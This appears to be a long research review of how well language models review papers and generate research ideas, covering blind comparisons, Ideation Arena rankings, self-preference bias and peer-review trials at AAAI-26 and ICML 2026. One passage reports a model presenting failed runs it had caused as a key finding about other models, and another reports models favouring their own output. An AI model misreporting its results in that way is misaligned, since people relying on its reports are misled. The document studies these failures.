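Even the best system missed about three quarters of the errors by the looser standard. Some of this gap arises because most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas the systems were designed for machine learning. Some of it comes from authors' vague explanations of their errors. One author wrote only that Lemma 9 had a flaw, and the Claude system's objection that the paper did not convincingly establish Lemmas 7 and 9 failed the strict standard. But a real error is also one that the authors themselves overlooked, so it is likely to be subtler than a contradiction that a model inserted into the text.

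SPOT, a benchmark released by Son and colleagues in 2025, contains 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched the benchmark's known errors. Some of the others may have been real but unrecorded, but a reader would have had to check about 16 reported errors to find one known to be real. The models tested are now well over a year old, and the clinical-trial results suggest that newer ones would find more.

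False alarms matter as much as detection, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error. Suppose 5% of papers have a decisive flaw, and a judge finds 90% of these flaws but also reports one in 10% of sound papers. Out of 100 papers, it will flag about 14, and nine or ten of those will be sound.

Systems differ greatly in how they balance missing real problems against raising invalid criticisms. On 78 papers, the CMU Paper Reviewer project reports that its own tool makes 4.7 criticisms per paper, with a precision (the share of criticisms that hold up) of 95.5%. OpenAIReview, another public tool, makes 18.6 per paper with a precision of 57.6%. The CMU tool therefore gives four or five valid criticisms per paper and almost no invalid ones, while OpenAIReview gives about eleven valid and eight invalid ones. An author with a week to revise might prefer OpenAIReview, but an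 editor who needs to trust each objection would prefer the CMU tool.

### A useful review and a correct verdict

A review can make many good points and still miss the one flaw that should decide the verdict. Suppose a draft has ten ordinary weaknesses and one that invalidates the main result. A model finds eight of the ordinary weaknesses and has a 30% chance of finding the decisive one, while a human reviewer finds four and has a 50% chance. A reader who counts good points will always choose the model's review, but an editor deciding whether to publish would do better to ask the human.

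Blind comparison can hide this difference. Judges who don't know about the decisive flaw cannot penalise a review for missing it, and may distrust the only reviewer who mentions it. A model may also find the flaw but list it ninth among 15 comments, or describe it correctly and still recommend acceptance, as happened in the earlier tests of soundness.

A model's verdict on a manuscript can be wrong even when its comments are good. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals, human reviewers initially recommended rejecting 73% of the manuscripts, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. Part of the difference is in each reviewer's threshold for rejection. ChatGPT recommended major revisions for another 68%, so an editor who treated those as rejections would turn down about as many manuscripts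 as the human reviewers did, though not necessarily the same ones. An editor who did the same with Gemini's recommendations would reject only a third.

In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) similarly distinguishes helping authors improve a paper from deciding what to publish. Turner thinks King and Worthington's results justify a larger role for models in the first task, but wants an accountable person to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal. Because this argument is about accountability, it would still apply if models judged importance well.

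Authors can also tolerate more mistakes than editors can. They know their own paper and can quickly dismiss a comment that misreads it, so a review with ten good suggestions and three wrong ones may still be very useful. They can tolerate fewer mistakes when a journal requires them to answer every point. Li describes an AI review with more than 30 bullet points, some of them trivial, and the authors would have had to answer each one.

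## Blind comparisons of model and human ideas

Researchers test generators in much the same way, by asking experts to rate research ideas without telling them whether a person or a model wrote each one. In the first large experiment of this kind, experts rated a model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. In a follow-up study, other researchers carried out some of the ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

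### Ratings of ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 language-processing researchers to write one idea each. Every idea had to be about prompting (how to instruct a language model), because such projects need little computing power. The researchers chose from seven topics, such as factuality or coding, and spent an average of 5.5 hours on their ideas.

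The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024), read related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic. A program then deleted every idea that closely resembled an earlier one, which left about 200. Claude turned these into full proposals and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. It had picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time when given pairs of ICLR submissions that the researchers had converted into proposals. Si also chose 49 of Claude's proposals by hand, including 17 that Claude had picked.

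After a model had rewritten all the proposals in a uniform style, 79 experts wrote 298 blind reviews. The table gives the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas | Claude's ideas, chosen by Claude | Claude's ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
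| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Novelty was the only measure on which both sets of Claude's ideas beat the human ideas in all three of the study's statistical tests. The last two columns also compare a model and a person as judges of the same pool of proposals. Si's choices scored half a point higher overall than Claude's. This suggests Si was the better judge, but a difference of this size could be chance.

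The comparison with people was uneven. Claude's entries were the best of about 200 proposals per topic, while 37 of the 49 researchers thought of their idea during the study. On average, they ranked their ideas in about the top 43% of their past ideas, so these were typical ideas rather than their best. Claude's proposals were also about 30% longer, which may have made them look more thorough.

The reviewers didn't agree much with one another. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half put an idea on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same calculation gives 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for a set of ICLR 2024 papers, so proposals seem to be harder to judge than finished papers. The best of five model judges agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time.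 Random disagreement mostly cancels in the averages, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead in novelty, but a bias shared by many reviewers could.

One such bias might be a preference for exciting proposals. The reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with how exciting they found an idea and at only 0.10 with how feasible they thought it was. Their comments on Claude's ideas often mention vague methods, unsuitable datasets and excessive costs. For example, one proposal required further training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters.

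### Ratings after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas and find out whether they worked. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of those topics, without knowing its source. People had written 19 of the ideas and Claude had written 24.

The researchers had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a four-page paper. This work took 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts, who like the researchers didn't know the sources of the ideas, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

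| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Claude's ideas before | Claude's ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of Claude's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, and ended up lower on each. The finding that Claude's ideas lost their lead is well supported, but the finding that they fell behind is not, because none of the differences after execution is statistically significant if each idea counts once.

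Luck probably explains some of the fall. Before execution, these 24 ideas had scored up to 0.55 points higher than the average for the ideas Claude had selected, and ideas with lucky first scores tend to score lower with new reviewers. This effect can explain less than 30% of the fall on each measure.

### Weak ideas or misled reviewers

The result may mean that Claude's ideas were weak, or that they were no worse than other ideas but were written in a way that led reviewers to expect too much. Poor execution could also have lowered the scores, so Si and colleagues checked for that first. Reviewers rated the two groups of papers as almost equally faithful to the original ideas (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10) and gave their code the same average score. The researchers who carried out the ideas had made about three changes per idea in both groups, all to experimental details.

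For six of Claude's ideas and none of the human ones, the researchers replaced the people who were meant to assess the results, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic scoring to save time and money. In at least one case, this removed a feature that had excited the first reviewers. But when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the scores of Claude's remaining ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

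They then compared the reviews written before and after execution. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work, or made their praise conditional on good results. Reviewers of the finished papers almost always discussed the results. They also criticised missing comparisons, poor metrics and high computing costs, which the proposal reviewers had rarely mentioned. Some of these weaknesses were probably visible in the proposals, since the template asked for a detailed experiment plan.

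The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. Claude's ideas worked less well than reviewers had predicted. The reviewers' predictions for the human ideas were right on average, but they did not predict which ones would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for Claude's. With so few ideas, a moderate true correlation is still possible, and noise in both rounds of reviews pulls the measured correlation towards zero.

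This also weakens tests that score model judges by experts' ratings of proposals. Wen and colleagues avoided the problem by using experimental outcomes instead.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, describe a similar weakness. They paired untested rewrites of 26 ideas with the originals, which researchers had carried out. A judge shown only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been real improvements, but the judge could not tell which.

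### Ideas that copy existing work

An idea can also seem novel because the reviewer doesn't know the paper it comes from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for copying in 50 AI-written documents. They generated 36 of these, all new proposals, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a slightly cheaper version of the 2024 study's system. Four more were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were complete papers by an earlier system, The AI Scientist.

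When an expert reported substantial copying, Gupta and Pruthi asked the original authors to confirm it. They confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%). In seven of these, the proposed method matched existing methods step for step, and in the other five, a large part of it came from two or three earlier papers. The share rises to 36% if we include the cases in which the original authors did not reply.

Two of the four examples from the 2024 study were among the confirmed cases. One, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposes a way to measure how confident a language model is in its answers. It follows a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues but uses different terms, such as "resonance graph" for what Lin and colleagues call a weighted adjacency matrix. The 2024 reviewers had given this proposal an average overall score of 6, well above what was typical.

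To filter out copying, the system had Claude compare each proposal with the ten most similar papers it could find. The filter removed only about 1% of proposals. In a separate test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Claude recognised 89% of the copies when it was given the original paper, but only 51% when it had to find the paper first, so its main difficulty was the literature search. Newer models with better search tools may do better.

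Experts who expect to find copying may see too much of it, and in four cases the original authors lowered an expert's score by two or more points on the five-point scale. Gupta and Pruthi also didn't put human proposals through the same search, so their study cannot show that models copy more often than people do. But it shows that blind reviewers can give good scores to already published ideas, which makes the novelty ratings from 2024 less convincing.

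### A preference for combining existing work

Models also tend to produce the same kinds of ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that each paper built on. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then classified the human and model ideas by the gap they address and the method they use.

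Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the models' ideas aimed to bridge a gap between separate literatures, methods or kinds of evidence, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones. People more often changed one specific thing. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to a single sentence, "replace" was the main verb for 9% of human ideas and 1% of the ideas from two of the models. "Integrate" was the main verb for 2% of human ideas and 34% of the ideas from those two models.

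The task may exaggerate this difference. The prompt told models to look for gaps across a handful of related papers, which encourages them to connect those papers, whereas the human authors had started from their own experience and failed attempts. But results were similar with other wordings of the prompt and with summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. The study also compares each model with thousands of research teams, and any single researcher would also have a narrower range than all those teams combined. The models' narrow range will still matter if many researchers ask the same few models for ideas.

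Using several models may not help much. For the same earlier works, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek V4 Flash were more similar to each other than either model's ideas were to the human ones. This resembles the correlated errors of model judges.

Individual ideas can still be good when their range is narrow. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific than the human ones, and Chen and colleagues did not test which ideas would work. But a judge has less to gain from choosing among similar ideas.

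The evidence on whether reasoning makes models' ideas more varied is mixed. When Chen and colleagues let models reason before answering, the share of bridging ideas rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Bao and colleagues had 26 models propose hypotheses for puzzles from recent preprints, and found that reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as the human authors', while other models' were less varied. The two studies measured different things, since Bao and colleagues looked at how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, and ideas on very different subjects can still all combine two existing methods.

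Bao and colleagues also found that models almost never hypothesize that an expected effect does not exist. The human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 91% of the cases where the human authors proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did.

Economics shows a similar concentration. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, examined 912 complete papers from an automated research system. Of these, 74% used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over time when a policy affects only one of them. Among 41 human papers from two leading journals, 24% used it. Part of the difference arises because the system is designed to look for policy changes that suit this method. When models scored the papers, the gap between the human and automated papers was larger for the quality of the ideas (2.2 standard deviations) than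 for their execution (0.9). However, the models that scored the ideas were trained on journal prestige, which favours papers from leading journals.

### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and nobody has repeated the execution study on the same scale with a current model. The newest blind comparison is by Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*. Six models, mostly small and cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote research proposals using only literature from before 2026. Eleven reviewers then rated 96 of the proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The scores below are out of 100:

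| | Papers from 2026 | Average of six models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

The models trailed the human papers most on expected success and least on presentation, which fits what happened to Claude's ideas after execution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers on three measures, but it contributed only 16 proposals, so its scores are imprecise. The comparison also favors the human papers because their researchers had already carried out their ideas and had probably dropped many that failed. Reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so prejudice against AI could also have lowered the models' scores.

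Zhong and colleagues also looked at whether models propose what researchers go on to do. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the overlap with ideas in 2026 papers was only 18% of the overlap among those papers. Reviewers expected less success from proposals without a human counterpart than from those with one, which is evidence against seeing the unmatched proposals as opportunities that researchers had missed. But overlap is a poor guide to a model's quality, since Llama 4 Scout's proposals overlapped most with the human papers and got the lowest ratings.

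Models seem to do better when someone else has chosen the goal. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), experts defined eight projects. A researcher and three models from 2024 and 2025 each wrote a one-page plan for every project. Four human reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the models' plans 3.51. The scores covered clarity, methods, resources and feasibility, but not novelty or importance.

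Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored the same plans and rated the models' plans about 0.9 points higher than the human ones. In tests by Bao and colleagues, model judges also rated models' hypotheses as more novel than those of the human authors. Experiments that rely on model judges may therefore give models' ideas higher scores than human reviewers would. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), which draws on more than 6,000 blind comparisons by experts, model judges disagreed with the experts most about feasibility.

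Working with a model did not clearly improve people's ideas either. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), proposals from teams of people and AI scored 0.04 points higher than those from all-human teams, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. The all-human teams scored 0.22 points higher on feasibility.

Where experiments are easy to run, researchers can test every proposal instead of judging them. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), GPT-5 wrote and ran the code for other models' ideas on two machine-learning tasks, and 42% to 78% of the ideas ran successfully. The best of 50 ideas from Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, beat the standard solution on both tasks. This result shows little about the typical idea, but it does show that a model can produce ideas that work, even if neither people nor models could have picked them in advance.

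## Studies that test the same models in both roles

Most of the studies so far tested judges and generators separately, with different models and research, so those differences may explain part of any gap between the roles. A few studies put the same models in both roles. The largest, *Ideation Arena*, also used the same experts as the standard for both.

### Fourteen models as generators

The 14 models, all from 2024 or 2025, wrote research proposals in computer science. For each task, the researchers gave every model the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a published paper. The model had to find a gap in this literature and propose a method, without searching the web. Then 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons between two proposals for the same task, without knowing which systems had written them. They judged overall quality by choosing the idea they would rather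 spend time and resources on.

Each model gets a chess-style rating from its wins and losses. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-5.1 came first with 1294 points and GPT-4o last with 830, a gap that corresponds to winning about 94% of comparisons. Random halves of the experts produced almost the same ranking, so the order hardly depends on who did the comparing. In small pilots in biology and physics, with four experts each, four of the systems finished in the same order as in computer science.

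These ratings measure how good a proposal looks on paper, which Si and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of how well an idea would work. The experts also judged novelty without looking up other papers, so a disguised copy of existing work could have scored well. They rated no human proposals, so the ratings show which models are better than others, but not how close any of them comes to an expert.

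### The same models as judges

The same 14 models then judged the pairs that the experts had compared. The table shows how often they matched an expert's verdict. Random guessing scores slightly above 50% because of how the measure credits ties. Importance is what *Ideation Arena* calls significance.

| | Random guessing | Average judge | Best judge | A second expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 50.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% | 56.8% |
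| Novelty | 51.3% | 63.0% | 68.5% | 54.4% |
| Feasibility | 51.7% | 58.4% | 64.6% | 53.8% |
| Importance | 51.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 56.5% |
| Specificity | 51.1% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 55.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge on everything except specificity, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet beat it. The models were weakest on feasibility, where the average judge was only about seven points better than random guessing. Experts also agreed least about feasibility, so noise in their verdicts may explain some of this result. Length may explain some of it too, because among systems of similar strength, experts called the longer proposal more feasible 56.5% of the time, while the model judges showed almost no such preference.

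The model and expert figures in the last column can't be directly comparable. Taken at face value, they mean that even GPT-4o, the worst judge, predicted an expert's overall verdict better than a second expert did. But if two experts agree on only 56.8% of pairs, no judge can match individual experts on more than about 68% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro matched them on 72.6%. The study also reports a Krippendorff's α (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.61, which would normally mean that experts agreed on about 80% of pairs. Its conclusion that models cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences is correct, but whether a second expert would do better is unclear.

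The comparisons covered 24 systems, including ten agents built on two of the models, and some systems were much better than others. A judge that always chose the proposal from the higher-rated system, without reading either proposal, would be right about 73% of the time. The best model judge read the full proposals and did no better. Some of the judges' accuracy probably comes from telling detailed proposals from thin ones, which would help less in choosing among several proposals by the same model.

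### Whether the best generators are the best judges

If one underlying ability made models good at both roles, the two rankings should look alike. On overall quality they don't:

| Model | Rating as generator | Rank as generator | Accuracy as judge | Rank as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1294 | 1 | 64.3% | 9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 1221 | 2 | 64.6% | 7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1221 | 3 | 68.8% | 2 |
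| Kimi K2 | 1134 | 4 | 65.1% | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1116 | 5 | 62.8% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1100 | 6 | 63.3% | 11 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1094 | 7 | 64.8% | 6 |
| o3 | 1084 | 8 | 62.7% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1070 | 9 | 72.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1069 | 10 | 63.6% | 10 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1029 | 11 | 64.4% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 952 | 12 | 65.8% | 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 929 | 13 | 65.5% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 830 | 14 | 59.5% | 14 |

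For overall quality, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.06, and it drops to −0.17 without GPT-4o, which came last in both. For the separate qualities, the correlation ranges from −0.06 for feasibility to 0.38 for specificity. But 14 models are too few for a precise estimate, and the true correlation for overall quality could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

The ranking of judges is also unstable. Eleven of the 14 models had accuracies within about three points of each other. When the researchers reran 11 judges on 500 comparisons, showing each pair in both orders, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 65.3% and Claude 4.5 Opus's rose to 68.9%. The original and rerun rankings of these 11 judges correlate at only 0.58. The correlation between generating and judging was 0.44 in the rerun, mostly because the rerun left out Gemini 3 Pro and the two Grok models, which had all ranked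 higher as judges than as generators.

These results are consistent with a moderate link between the two abilities or with no link. But a developer can't assume that the model that writes the best proposals will also be the best judge of them, because GPT-5.1 clearly won the first contest and was an average judge in both tests.

### Models that assess their own research

A generator also has to judge what it produces, for example when it decides which result matters or whether a draft is finished. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested this with tasks from its own work. In the first round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models did 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*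 that the best models met 65% of the requirements.

One of the failures in that round was an error of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. The models tested in that round suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

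Newer models did better in November but had similar weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch's standards. These models therefore fell short of Epoch's staff in both roles, but the tasks came from one organisation, which also graded the work.

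A second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found better judgment. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference submissions, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts, seeing only the finished paper and a review form. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then graded the model's papers as they would grade a conference paper.

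The researchers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The model's self-review had never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It had also raised points similar to all eight core criticisms that Kirgis and colleagues list from the human reviews. For example, one paper tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Both the human reviewer and the self-review objected that the evidence was far too narrow for this conclusion.

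But the self-reviews listed these points among many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as about equally serious. It added caveats and narrowed its claims when it should have changed the data or the method. It also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) used this tool on other papers written by agents and concludes that it cannot be trusted on its own.

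Kirgis and colleagues see the self-reviews as a sign that models can judge research they cannot yet produce. They also note that the main weakness of this evidence is that both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. The overlap in specific criticisms is better evidence, although a long enough list of objections will include most of the right ones.

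### Whether models favour their own work

The two studies seem to disagree about whether models rate their own work too generously, perhaps partly because they measured different things. Epoch's finding is about comparisons with human work, while the self-reviewer judged each draft against a conference's standards. A model can rank its own paper above a better human one and still reject both, so the two results may be compatible.

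A preference for one's own output is only a bias if the output is no better than the alternative. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that real differences in quality may explain part of the preference in earlier studies. A simple measure that allows for this is

self-preference = share of pairs in which the model prefers its own output − share in which experts do

If a model prefers its own proposals to human ones 60% of the time and experts prefer them 40% of the time, its self-preference is 20 points. It would be zero if the experts also preferred them 60% of the time. Epoch's result is useful because people had already found the human work better, which gives a baseline for the model's preference.

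Early experiments measured self-preference without such a standard. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, models scored summaries of the same article from 1 to 5. If GPT-4 gave its own summary a 3 and Claude 2's a 2, Claude 2's normalised score was 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4, where 0.5 would mean no preference. GPT-4 was also much better than two weaker models at recognising its own text, so better models may have more opportunity to favour their own text. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse.

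Models may also favour text by other models. Dataconomy reports on a study in which GPT-4 and several other older models chose between two comparable products, films or academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a model. The judges consistently preferred the item described by a model. King and Worthington's more recent test found no such advantage: human reviews did no better after Claude had rewritten them in its own style. The difference may come from newer judges or from the task, since a review contains specific criticisms to judge, while a short description contains little besides the writing.

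Self-preference matters more for some uses than for others. Suppose a model adds one point to the score of everything it writes. The extra point has no effect when the model picks the best of ten of its own proposals, because all ten get it. But the model will wrongly choose its own proposals over slightly better human ones, and it will accept too many of its own when judging them against a fixed standard.

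### The Generative AI Paradox

In 2023, the best-known evidence suggested that models were better at generating than at judging. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models can produce expert-like work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. If g is performance at generating, u is performance at understanding, and ε is some sizeable margin, the claim is that

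if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε

This claim compares models with people, so it can hold even if a model scores higher at judging than at generating, as long as a person who generates equally well would judge much better than the model.

West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common sense. On ten of them, at least one of the models beat people at writing an answer but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. The models did especially badly when the wrong answers were close to the right one. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong options were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were close to the truth. The models also often made mistakes about texts they had just written. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent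 years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

Across tasks, people who did better at generating also tended to do better at choosing, but this relationship was weaker for GPT-4. The weak correlation in *Ideation Arena* looks similar, but it compares different models on one task rather than one model on different tasks.

The 2023 test set a lower standard for generators than for judges. Generators only had to satisfy crowdworkers, who often preferred GPT-4's answers because they were longer and more elegant, while judges had to pick one particular answer. The test assumed a human baseline for questions about a person's own writing instead of measuring it. None of the tasks involved research, where experts would set a higher standard for generators.

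Later work shows that the paradox is not a general rule, because models sometimes judge better than they generate. Davidson and colleagues found that models recognised new facts before they could produce them, and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, Opus 4.8 described flaws in its papers that it could not fix. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own failed runs is closer to the 2023 pattern, because the model could run the experiment but did not understand what had happened in it. Which role models perform better seems to depend a lot on how hard the judgment is. Recognising that a paper is far below a conference's standard is easier than noticing that a surprising result comes from a setup error.

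### Which meanings of "better" these studies can decide

If "better" means closer to human experts, the study by Kirgis and colleagues gives the most direct answer. Opus 4.8 was much closer to the experts as a critic than as an author, but only on two papers. *Ideation Arena* cannot settle the question because it lacks human proposals and a clear figure for agreement between experts. Epoch found that models did worse than its employees in both roles, but its results do not show which gap was larger.

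All 14 models in *Ideation Arena* beat random guessing on every quality when they acted as judges. Their performance as generators can't be clearly compared with chance, because generation has no natural equivalent of random guessing.

How useful a model's output is depends on who acts on it. Opus 4.8's self-reviews contained enough information for a good researcher to abandon a weak approach, but they were of little use to an agent that responded by adding caveats. Epoch's staff would have had to find and fix mistakes in every piece of output, even those that met most of the requirements.

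Tests of a single model should be best at answering the question in its last meaning, how much a model gains from selecting among its own outputs, but none of these studies measured that gain. The closest evidence comes from the agents in *Ideation Arena*. AI-Researcher, which has a model develop several directions and choose among them, raised DeepSeek V3.2's rating by 177 points. ResearchAgent, which has a model score and revise its proposal repeatedly, lowered it by 189 points. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the effect of the model's own judgment is unknown. A direct test would have each model write ten proposals for a task and choose one, and then have experts compare its choice with another of the ten picked at random. A dataset of conceptual arguments from alignment research could support a similar test.

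## What happened when models were put to work

The studies so far mostly used papers and proposals whose outcomes did not depend on the models. Since 2025, conferences have also had models review live submissions, and researchers have had models write papers for real venues and work on open problems.

### One AI review for every AAAI-26 paper

In autumn 2025, AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in its full review round. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per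 paper. Every AI review was labelled as such, gave no score or recommendation, and supplemented at least two human reviews.

Leaving out scores avoided lenient verdicts. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), GPT-5, the model that AAAI used, reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference and accepted nearly two thirds of them. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions, although it may have accepted a larger share of those 137.

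Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. Of these, 2,009 concerned AI reviews and 3,825 concerned human ones. Respondents rated the reviews on nine criteria from −2 to 2. The table gives the AI reviews' five largest advantages and all three of their disadvantages:

| Criterion | AI reviews' lead over human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
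| Raising points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

The committee members saw the AI reviews as an addition to human ones. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

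Many survey respondents found the AI reviews helpful, which fits most of the blind comparisons of written reviews. But these ratings were not blind, so respondents' attitudes to AI could have raised or lowered them. People chose whether to respond, and fewer than 9% of the AI reviews got even one rating. Respondents credited the AI reviews with finding technical errors, but nobody checked whether those errors were real. And because every paper got an AI review, there is no comparison group to show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

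In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The system also did worst on significance in a test with 783 planted errors, where it found 45% of the errors about significance and 76% of those about correctness. The stage devoted to significance had found 53% of the significance errors, so the system dropped some when it put the final review together. Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar weakness in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where its self-reviews buried the decisive objections among minor ones.

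### The ICML 2026 experiment

Reviewers also use models on their own initiative, often without telling anyone. ICML 2026 tested whether the rules about this affect which papers are accepted. One policy banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work.

Among the papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth (1,686) to the ban. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, the conference accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. The organisers also randomly assigned willing reviewers to a policy. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

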